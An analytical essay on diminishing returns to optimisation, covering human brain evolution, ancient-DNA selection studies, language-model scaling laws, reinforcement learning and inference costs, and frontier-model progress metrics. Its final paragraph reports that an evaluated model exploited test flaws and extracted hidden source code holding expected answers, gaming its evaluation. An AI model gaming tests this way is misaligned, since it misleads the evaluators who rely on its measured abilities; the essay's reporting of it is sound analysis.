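Human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and presumably many small adjustments. Yudkowsky doesn't regard the lack of a largely new organ as evidence of weak selection, because complex machinery has to evolve in sequence.

Suppose mutation B is useful only to individuals who already have mutation A. While A is rare, B hardly ever helps anyone, so selection can't favour it much. A third mutation that depends on both can't spread much until both are common. Improvements that depend on one another like this have to spread one after another, while independent ones can spread at the same time.

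Yudkowsky's formulas for the spread of a new mutation show how long each link takes. With a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000, the chance of spreading, $2s$, is 6 per cent, and the time, $2\ln(N)/s$, is

$$\frac{2\ln(500{,}000)}{0.03} \approx 875 \text{ generations}$$

or about 22,000 years. The 1.8 million years since *H. erectus* on Yudkowsky's figures contain 72,000 generations, enough for 82 such mutations in strict succession. B can start to benefit before everyone has A, so perhaps twice as many would fit.

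That leaves out the wait for B to appear. A population of 500,000 people carries a million copies of each gene. If a DNA change arises about once in 100 million copies, it appears in that population about once every 100 generations. Only 6 per cent of these mutations spread, so the average wait for a successful one is about 1,700 generations, which is longer than it then takes to spread. Many different mutations might have the same effect as B, which would shorten the wait, as would a larger population.

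Dependence between mutations is therefore a good explanation for why no new brain organs evolved, but it doesn't show that later improvements became harder to achieve. Under these formulas, doubling the advantage of every mutation halves both the wait and the time it takes to spread, whether the mutation comes early or late in the chain.

### How small a useful mutation can be

In the central step of his argument, Yudkowsky uses the same formulas to set a lower limit on returns. If each new mutation brought a smaller advantage than the last, most would disappear by chance and the rest would take an enormous time to spread, so evolution would nearly stop. Since it didn't stop, he reasons, the returns on individual mutations can't have fallen far. Evidence of stronger selection should then lead us to believe that humans are vastly cleverer than chimpanzees, because so much selection would have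 produced a large improvement.

But the formulas limit a mutation's effect on fitness, not on ability. We can write its advantage as

$$s = b\,a$$

where $a$ is the ability it adds and $b$ is the extra fitness that each point of ability brings. Suppose that competition becomes ten times as sensitive to ability.

| | Extra fitness per point ($b$) | Points added ($a$) | Advantage ($s$) |
|---|---|---|---|
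| Before | 1% | 3 | 3% |
| After | 10% | 0.3 | 3% |

Both mutations have a 6 per cent chance of spreading and take 875 generations to do so. The later one adds a tenth as much ability, so returns have fallen tenfold even though the genes spread just as fast.

Yudkowsky acknowledges this possibility, which he says would require small cognitive advantages to bring outsized rewards, for example through runaway sexual selection, in which everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly cleverest. He accepts that we should lower our estimate of returns to the extent that this happened, but thinks that only a "baroque interpretation" of the evidence would give diminishing returns overall.

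I don't think it is so baroque. A rise in $b$ is one of the main ways selection on ability can intensify, and Yudkowsky considers intensification almost certain. It doesn't require anything as exotic as a peacock's tail, because in any contest where the slightly better competitor takes the whole prize, a small difference in ability can make a large difference to the number of surviving children. The limit would still hold only if selection had intensified in some other way, for example because people came to differ more in ability while each point remained worth the same.

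The limit is also well below 3 per cent for a mutation that arose 1.8 million years ago. It had 72,000 generations to spread through a population of 500,000, so an advantage of 0.036 per cent, about 82 times smaller, would have been enough. Only about one such mutation in 1,400 would escape loss by chance, so a population would need a huge supply of them. Yudkowsky is right that a long series of such weak mutations could not have evolved one after another in the time, but this does not rule out a large number spreading at once.

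Variants that are already common avoid most of these difficulties. In the earlier example, half the population carries the good variant of each of 100 genes. If each good variant has an advantage of 0.1 per cent, its share rises from 50 to about 60 per cent in 400 generations, or 10,000 years. This raises the average score from 50 to 60, a gain of two standard deviations, even though no variant has reached everyone. A new mutation with the same advantage would have a 0.2 per cent chance of spreading and would need 26,000 generations to do so.

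After 4,000 generations, or 100,000 years, about 98 per cent of people would carry each good variant, and further gains would depend on new ones. *The Columbian Exchange* explains that interbreeding with other populations can introduce useful variants much faster than mutation does, and that many copies arrive at once, so chance is less likely to eliminate them. Over two million years, though, mutation has to supply most of the new variants, so Yudkowsky's limit partly applies again.

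*Continuing the takeoffs debate* summarises an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that evolution smoothly improves fitness, which is what it optimises, but can change other traits very suddenly. If ancestral apes were under little pressure to solve problems and later hominins were under a lot, ability could have risen sharply without any change in the returns to each unit of selection.

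### The price of a larger brain

How far $b$ rose depends on why larger brains were an advantage. If people mainly competed to outwit one another, an arms race could have made small differences in ability increasingly valuable. If they mainly needed their brains to find and prepare food, we have less reason to expect such an increase.

Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner modelled the evolution of human brain size in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018). Simulated individuals divided a limited supply of energy between growing and running a brain, maintaining the rest of the body, and reproducing. The researchers varied the challenges these individuals needed their brains for and calculated what brain and body sizes would evolve. The model produced adults with human-sized bodies and brains when the challenges were 60 per cent ecological, 30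 per cent cooperative and 10 per cent competition between groups. Competition between individuals seemed unimportant.

That result favours Yudkowsky, because it leaves less room for a contest in which slight advantages win outsized prizes. But it is far from decisive, because the percentages depend on the model's assumptions about how skill turns into energy. Under other assumptions, a different mix of challenges might produce a similar brain, so producing a brain of the right size doesn't show that the model has the right history.

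The brain's energy needs are another reason to doubt that selection pressure was constant. Suppose a slightly larger brain raises fitness by 3 per cent through better thinking and lowers it by 2.5 per cent because it needs more food. The net advantage is 0.5 per cent. If cooking or better hunting reduces the loss to 2 per cent, the net advantage doubles, even though the benefit of better thinking is unchanged. If food becomes scarce and the loss rises to 3 per cent, the advantage disappears and brains stop growing. A pause in the fossil record may therefore mean that feeding a larger brain reduced fitness more than before, rather than that good mutations ran out.

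### What genes show about recent selection

DNA gives more direct evidence of selection than skulls do. In 2007 John Hawks and colleagues argued that human genetic adaptation had sped up greatly in the last 40,000 years. They dated favoured variants by the length of the intact stretch of DNA around each one, since the shuffling of genes between generations gradually breaks these stretches up. They attributed the acceleration mainly to population growth, because more people produce more new mutations.

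Yudkowsky was "shocked" to hear that the rate of evolutionary change might have risen a hundredfold since the start of farming. He noted that much of this change may have been in digesting milk and wheat or adapting skin colour to different latitudes. He also thought the faster rate could mean that evolution made some contribution to humanity's gains in the last ten thousand years.

A weakness of dating variants this way is that the shuffling erases the traces of old selection, so recent cases are easier to find. Later work also gave reasons to doubt that many new mutations had swept through whole populations. Hernandez and colleagues reported in 2011 that such classic sweeps had been rare in recent human evolution, and other geneticists found hardly more fixed differences between populations than chance would produce.

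Ancient DNA allows a better test, because researchers can track a variant's frequency through time. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East and 6,438 modern ones. For each of 9.7 million variants, they tested whether its frequency had moved consistently in one direction by more than migration and population mixing could explain. They found 479 places in the genome with a probability of selection above 99 per cent. Outside a region of densely packed immune genes, the typical advantage or disadvantage was about 0.9 per cent.

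Akbari and his colleagues also tested groups of variants using polygenic scores, which add up many variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people today. The average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, with a standard error of 0.12. Nearly all of that rise happened more than 2,000 years ago. The scores for years of schooling and household income also rose, by 0.63 and 1.12 standard deviations. These trends come from many tiny shifts, since they had to drop between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome before the three trends stopped being significant.

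This is evidence that selection on variants linked to thinking can work without new mutations that spread to everyone, which matters for the shape of returns. It is much weaker evidence about how clever people were. If the polygenic score accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in test results, for example, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score would correspond to about 3.5 IQ points, not 11. Even that assumes the variants had the same effects in early farmers as in people who have been to school.

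Intelligence tests did not exist in the Stone Age, so selection must have acted on something other than test scores. The genetic variants that raise these scores overlap heavily with variants that lower body fat and other risk factors for diabetes, so selection for leaner bodies might have raised the scores as a by-product. Akbari and his colleagues also could not tell whether selection had favoured the cognitive or the non-cognitive traits that contribute to success at school.

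Errors in adjusting for ancestry are a less likely explanation. Akbari and his colleagues repeated the schooling test with effects measured in East Asians, whose ancestry patterns are unrelated to those of ancient Europeans, and found the same trend. Comparisons within families also supported the trend, though only modestly, with P values of 0.016 to 0.029.

The scores for brain volume showed no trend, which is one more reason not to treat brain size as a measure of selection for intelligence. If DeSilva and his colleagues are right that brains shrank by about one standard deviation over the same ten thousand years, then volume fell while the score linked to test performance rose.

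### Selection that changed direction

Akbari and colleagues conclude that the strength of selection on individual variants is "unlikely to have been constant over time". One variant that raises the risk of tuberculosis rose from a frequency of almost zero to about 9 per cent between roughly 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3 per cent. About a third of the favoured variants arose so long ago that, at their estimated advantage, they should have spread to everyone by now. Selection must have begun to favour them more recently or changed over time. In Iceland, selection over the past century has lowered the genetic score for schooling, the opposite of the long-term trend.

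In *How human evolution has been speeding up* (2026), Hawks welcomes the study as confirmation of his 2007 model. The study is more cautious and calls changing selection on individual variants the simplest explanation for its results. It offers an overall increase in selection, caused by rapidly changing ways of life, as another. A rise or a reversal in selection would break the assumption of constant pressure, but only a sustained rise would systematically make returns look better than they were.

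There is decent evidence that selection on traits involving blood, immunity and inflammation was stronger in the Bronze Age than before. The evidence for a similar rise is borderline for behavioural traits, and there is none for mental and psychiatric traits. An acceleration in human evolution as a whole therefore doesn't by itself show that selection on brains accelerated.

Ten thousand years is only about half a per cent of the time since brains began their main period of growth. The Debrief's *10,000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating* (2026) quotes David Reich, who led the research group, as calling the period from one to two million years ago the most important in human evolution. Researchers can't yet study that period with ancient DNA.

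Comparisons between species cover a longer period but measure less. *Analysis of Human Accelerated DNA Regions Using Archaic Hominin Genomes* examines stretches of DNA that hardly changed in other vertebrates but changed quickly on the human line. About 8 per cent of the human changes in these regions are missing from Neanderthals and Denisovans, so they became universal relatively recently. The changes tend to cluster in time, as they would if selection came in bursts. But some may have spread because of a bias in how cells repair DNA, which can favour certain DNA letters even when they bring no advantage. Bursts of change in these regions also don't necessarily reflect selection for intelligence.

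The genetic evidence makes it very unlikely that selection pressure on each variant was constant, and rather unlikely that pressure on intelligence was. It doesn't show that the pressure rose steadily from *Australopithecus* onwards. Yudkowsky still relies, for a steady rise, on the plausible idea that thinking mattered more to creatures who did more of it.

### Counting information instead of time

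Goetz has also proposed measuring input by the amount of information the genome gained, and has claimed that returns on this input were more than linear. The measure has some appeal, since two million years without useful genetic change would count as no input rather than a great deal. Humans also share about 95 per cent of their genetic material with chimpanzees, by Yudkowsky's figure, yet accomplish vastly more.

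One way to count the information is to ask how improbable the final result was at the start. If selection takes a variant from a share $p$ of the population's gene copies to all of them, it adds

$$\log_2(1/p) \text{ bits}$$

A variant that begins in half of the copies adds one bit. A new mutation in a population of 500,000 begins as one copy in a million and adds about 20 bits. If both have the same effect on ability, the common variant gives about 20 times as much ability per bit, only because it was more common at the start.

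It is also unclear which bits of information to count. Akbari and his colleagues estimate that sustained selection in one direction caused only about 2 per cent of the observed changes in variant frequencies, and many of those changes involved disease. The total genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees is therefore a poor measure of selection for intelligence. Counting irrelevant changes would alter only the slope of the returns curve if their proportion stayed constant, but if a growing share of selection fell on brains, the curve would bend too. Measuring selection in information therefore doesn't remove the problem that Yudkowsky had when measuring it in time.

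A small genetic change can also have a large physical effect. Suppose a single mutation, worth 20 bits, makes the cells that produce neurons divide one more time, doubling the number of neurons. Two such mutations multiply the number by four, and three by eight. Returns accelerate steeply if we count neurons, but are linear if we count doublings. The mutations are so effective because they reuse a design that took hundreds of millions of years of earlier selection to build. Goetz may well be right that brains grew faster than the information added to the genome, but we could not infer from that whether each added bit improved problem-solving more than the last.

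## What more training buys when the method is fixed

Machine-learning researchers can keep the design and training method fixed and change only the amount of training, which nobody has managed with brains. They measure the amount of training by counting arithmetic operations. Chips perform these at a nearly constant rate, so the optimisation pressure within a run is close to constant.

Researchers can add compute by continuing a single run for longer or by starting separate runs with different compute budgets. Continuing a single run resembles keeping one population under selection. Separate runs also let researchers build a bigger network when the budget is bigger. Most published curves come from separate runs, so they show the best result for each budget rather than the progress of any one model.

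### A scaling law, term by term

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss would be 0.69 if $q$ were always one half, and zero if $q$ were always one.

In 2020 a group mostly at OpenAI trained networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) and fitted a very simple formula. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell as a power of training compute $C$:

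$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C_0$ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} = 0.89$, a cut of about 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$ times the compute, which is about a million.

The formula can't hold at every scale, because it predicts that loss approaches zero with enough compute, and text is partly unpredictable. After "she opened the", several words would make sense, and no amount of training reveals which one the writer chose. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually but saw no sign of this in the range they tested.

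Two years later a DeepMind group trained over 400 models and gave the unpredictable part its own term. The formula of Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, is

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The first term is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. It corresponds to choosing among about five equally likely tokens ($e^{1.69} = 5.4$). The second is the extra loss of a network that has only $N$ parameters, however well it learns. The third is the extra loss from stopping after $D$ tokens. Training compute is about $6ND$ operations, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger network and a longer run.

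Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they had learned from. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with roughly the compute that DeepMind had spent on its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters. The formula gives these losses:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
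| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited training | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted total | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, over 7 percentage points higher. A seemingly trivial reduction in loss can therefore come with a noticeable improvement in ability.

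The formula also shows how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute is split equally between parameters and tokens, so that each grows about 3.2-fold.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Predicted loss | Reducible part | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.937 | 0.247 | – |
| 10 | 1.865 | 0.175 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 1.814 | 0.124 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 1.778 | 0.088 | 0.036 |

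Returns diminish steeply, since the last step takes a hundred times as much extra compute as the first and reduces the loss by half as much. But the reducible part of the loss shrinks by a steady 29 per cent at each step. Its exponent is about 0.15, so halving it takes about 100 times the compute. The older formula gives a factor of a million, mainly because it applies to the whole loss, including the part due to the unpredictability of the text.

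A single model soon does worse than this. Under this formula, Chinchilla, with its 70 billion parameters, could never reach a loss below 1.773, however long it trained.

### What newer work has revised

The two groups disagreed about how to use a growing compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) put most of it into larger networks, while Hoffmann and colleagues split it evenly between larger networks and more training data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of the difference to Kaplan's group using smaller models and leaving some parameters out of the count. It finds that the results roughly agree after allowing for both.

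*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits data from Pythia, a family of open models, and finds that leaving the irreducible loss out of the formula changes the exponent nearly twofold. An exponent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the formula includes this term.

Liu and Gore (2026) go further in *Neural Scaling Universality*, arguing that the exponents hardly depend on the text or the details of the design. In their account, reducible loss falls inversely with the network's width and depth, and with the cube root of training time. They attribute the cube root to the function that turns the network's outputs into probabilities. When compute is allocated optimally, the loss falls as $C^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes $2^6 = 64$ times the compute. The formula fits the Chinchilla data and two other families of models well, but it is still a hypothesis, and many researchers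 think the exponents come from patterns in the training data.

If Liu and Gore are right, better data and better engineering shift the curve without changing its shape. One recent result fits this less well. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) changed how training uses its memory of earlier steps. The standard method needed up to 40 per cent more compute than theirs to reach the same loss, and this advantage held or grew as the models got larger. If it kept growing, the curve would have a different exponent, but their largest model had only 2.6 billion parameters.

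The supply of text is a more practical problem. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla formula assumes every token is new to the model, which is false once developers have to reuse text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a term for overfitting, in which a network learns the peculiarities of its training text. This term rises with network size and falls with the amount of data, so when text is scarce, a larger network can do worse. The formula predicted the results of larger runs better than competing formulas in 16 of 18 comparisons.

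*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also finds that model size and data interact in a way that separate terms for each do not capture. The power law covers only a middle range. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes a plateau before that range, where the model has too little data to do better than a crude guess, and the irreducible floor after it.

These revisions change how fast the loss falls and how far anyone can trust the extrapolation, but none of them turns diminishing returns into linear ones.

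### Small errors and long tasks

A model that makes slightly fewer mistakes may be able to finish much longer tasks. Suppose it gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the task. It completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Setting this to one half gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
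| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising the accuracy on each step, $p$, from 99 to 99.9 per cent multiplies the task length $n$ by ten, although it adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps. When errors are rare, $n$ is roughly $0.69/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon = 1 - p$ is the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the task length.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short-task tests make progress look slower than it is. It also suggests that task length may better reflect economic value, since employers often pay people for their time.

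The formula doesn't show that returns on compute accelerate, though. That depends on how fast compute reduces the error rate. If $\varepsilon$ falls as $C^{-\alpha}$, then $n$ grows as $C^{\alpha}$, and the curve bends upwards only if $\alpha$ is greater than one. Suppose that errors per step fall at the rate Liu and Gore give for reducible loss, with $\alpha = 1/6$:

| Compute | Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps gained | Steps gained per unit of compute |
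|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.00% | 69 | – | – |
| 10 | 99.32% | 101 | 32 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 99.54% | 149 | 48 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.68% | 219 | 70 | 0.08 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds more steps than the previous one, even though each extra unit of compute adds fewer steps than the unit before it. If a developer's compute grew tenfold every year, task length would grow exponentially, at 47 per cent a year, despite diminishing returns to compute. Reaching 693 steps would take a million times the original compute.

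Nobody has established that step errors follow the loss so closely. Much of the loss comes from details that don't matter to any task, such as which of two synonyms a writer picked, so errors on the steps that matter could fall much faster. The calculation shows only that compounding can't produce accelerating returns by itself.

### Whether errors are independent

The formula assumes that a model is as accurate on the hundredth step as on the first and never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues checked this by giving language models a simple task. Each model got a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had all the information it needed and didn't have to plan, so any failure was in carrying out an easy instruction.

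The experiment used seven open models from two families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth even the best got fewer than half of its totals right. At a constant 99 per cent accuracy per turn, it would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

Larger models lasted for many more turns, and Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the benefit of size was shrinking. But neither model family had more than four sizes, and parameter count is only one factor in training compute, so this is weak evidence about whether returns slow, hold steady or accelerate.

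To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model could see. When the record contained no mistakes, the smaller models still became less accurate by turn 100, presumably because long inputs are harder to handle. The more false totals the researchers inserted, the worse the later answers became. Models with over 200 billion parameters had almost no trouble with a long correct record but still did worse after one full of errors. So the errors aren't independent, because mistakes make further mistakes more likely.

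This can change the curve a lot. In an extreme case, the chance of an error at each step grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken. The number of steps a model can complete half the time then grows only with the square root of the improvement in accuracy, so making errors ten times rarer lets it complete tasks about three times as long, instead of ten times, with the same reliability.

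The problem largely disappeared in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Versions of the same open models trained to reason kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80 per cent success: 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the simple formula, these results imply accuracies per step of about 99.99, 99.95 and 99.81 per cent, differences that a test of single steps would hardly detect.

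Adding numbers is not much like a real project, where a worker can choose among many actions and go back to fix mistakes. A model that could fix its mistakes would complete longer tasks than the formula predicts. If it caught nine out of ten of its own errors in time, it would complete about ten times as many steps, even if it made errors just as often.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

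The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small language models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so extending the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness often came from the scoring. Many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer has ten digits and the model gets each right independently, the score changes like this:

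| Accuracy per digit | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If an answer counts only when every digit is right, a model whose accuracy per digit rises smoothly from 50 to 80 per cent seems to learn almost nothing at first, and then its score rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by how far they were from the correct string, and much of the jump disappeared. When they used more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero got a few answers right.

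That is a good reason not to treat a jump in scores as evidence of a sudden change inside the network, or of accelerating returns. But the jagged curve is as real as the smooth one, because someone who needs the right total on an invoice gets no benefit from nine correct digits out of ten. Rescoring some tasks also can't show that every ability appears gradually, so the general question remains open. The evidence on loss is clearer, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes it as falling smoothly and predictably as compute, data and parameters increase.

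### Reinforcement learning

Predicting text is now only the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The usual measure of progress is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor chip) finding out how pass rates rise with compute. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others that it had not seen. They fitted

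$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that achieves half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

The curve is S-shaped when compute is on a logarithmic axis. With $B = 1$, a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$ gives 9 per cent of the total gain, $C_{\text{mid}}$ gives 50 per cent, ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ gives 91 per cent and a hundred times gives 99 per cent. On a linear axis, returns diminish from the start if $B$ is one or less, and accelerate before they diminish if $B$ is greater than one. For $B = 1$, the formula is the same as that of the curve with a ceiling that Lenski's group fitted to the fitness of its bacteria. The bacteria's fitness later rose above that curve, but a pass rate must have a ceiling because it can't exceed 100 per cent.

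Different training recipes had different ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other adjustments only changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some recipes that looked better at small budgets were worse at large ones, so early gains alone are not a reliable way to judge a method.

A ceiling is also specific to a model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers this work, a much larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter model's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

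Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The prediction was close, but it covered only one doubling of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds that extrapolations are reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. It also finds that the plateau usually appears very late, and that before then a plain logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling, fits well too. The ceiling is therefore hard to estimate from a run that has not come near it.

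### The price of longer reasoning

A developer can also spend compute when somebody uses the model (inference compute), by letting it write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that both training and inference compute give logarithmic gains, so steady progress requires compute to rise exponentially.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models that a gain that takes 100 times as much inference compute takes roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. In an example from his web essay *How well does RL scale?*, this training improved the model somewhat even when its reasoning stayed the same length, but improved it much more by enabling it to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long.

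Ord thinks reinforcement learning seemed to need little compute only because developers started from a very low base. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero model used 3.75 per cent as much compute as its earlier training on text. If the text training takes 100 units of compute, the first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from about 104 to 138. The second raises it to 475, and the third to 3,850. Ord concludes that further progress of this kind would have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which users must pay for every time they run the model.

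Critics have mainly disputed the implications for costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that Ord's framing is useful but argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast, and that the data on reinforcement learning are limited. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has dropped quickly, but also that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, which supports part of Ord's case.

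Another reply is that models use more compute because they are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more compute on the same task. If a task takes a person ten times as long, a model can cost ten times as much to run without becoming more expensive relative to the person. In a related post, Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50 per cent time horizon for about 3 per cent of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the horizons have lengthened.

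*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* argues that logarithmic returns can still give steady progress, even at constant spending. If better algorithms multiply effective compute by 3 every year and better hardware multiplies it by 1.4, effective compute grows tenfold about every 1.6 years.

These are decent objections to the forecast that progress will soon become unaffordable. They barely weaken the claim about returns, because prices fall when people invent better methods and chips, and Ord's curves show what happens without those improvements. The ratio of 10,000 to 100 is much less certain than the general pattern, since it comes from a few charts of one company's models.

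How the extra reasoning is organised also matters. Sinha and colleagues found that long chains of reasoning greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn, whereas a majority vote among several separate answers helped only a little.

### Chess and other games

Game-playing programs have a much longer record of strength measured against compute, and their strength is judged by game results. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, who had helped build the chess machine Belle, played versions of it against one another, each searching a different number of moves ahead. Searching one move further takes several times as much computation, because the number of positions multiplies. Each extra move added fewer rating points than the one before, with the gain falling from roughly 300 points in shallow searches to little more than 100 in deep ones. Strength in rating points therefore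 grew more slowly than the logarithm of compute.

Andy Jones found a more regular pattern in 2021 with the board game Hex. He trained many neural networks to play it on small boards, and a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. He noticed that a very simple contest would give the same result. Let each player draw as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and let the highest number win. A player with twice as many draws holds two-thirds of all the numbers, so it has the highest one two-thirds of the time. In general

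$$\frac{\text{chance that A wins}}{\text{chance that B wins}} = \frac{C_A}{C_B}$$

This is the Elo formula with a rating of $400 \log_{10} C$. Until they play perfectly, the Hex players therefore gain 120 points per doubling of $C$, like the chess program in the earlier example, so their returns are logarithmic in rating points and linear in odds.

Jones also measured how far training could replace search during play. Ten times as much training cut the search needed for the same performance by a factor of about fifteen. Ord estimates a much lower return for language models, where 10,000 times the training improves performance as much as 100 times the inference. Jones's networks also learned by reinforcement, so the low return is not a general property of reinforcement learning. But Hex has fixed rules and an unlimited supply of practice games, and few of the tasks people want language models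 to do have either.

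## Separating returns from rising investment in frontier AI

When researchers hold the training method fixed, each further unit of compute usually adds less ability than the last. Yet the best AI systems have improved at a steady or rising pace for years. This is possible because the companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, buy more chips, hire more researchers, collect better data and improve their algorithms between one model and the next. To get a returns curve from a graph of ability against release date, we have to divide the gains by the growth in inputs, and the result depends heavily on which inputs we count.

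### How fast the best models have improved

The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024. Epoch AI estimates the rise at 14 points a year, using data up to 1 September 2026. An earlier edition of its dashboard, *Machine Learning Trends*, gave 15.5 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 13 to 18. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

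METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has grown exponentially. In March 2025, METR estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. That is probably too short, because METR's correction in March 2026 lowered the horizons of the newest models. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are close to four months.

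METR's newest update, from 20 November, is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

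Small differences in doubling time greatly change annual growth. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, compared with 8-fold if it doubles every four months, 10-fold for every 3.6 months and 17-fold for every 89 days. Epoch AI estimates that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, so a rise of 15 points a year implies a doubling every four months, which roughly supports the middle of this range.

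The horizons of the newest models are the least certain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR was then using. The November update adds much longer tasks, but human completion times are harder to establish for week-long tasks than for hour-long ones. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

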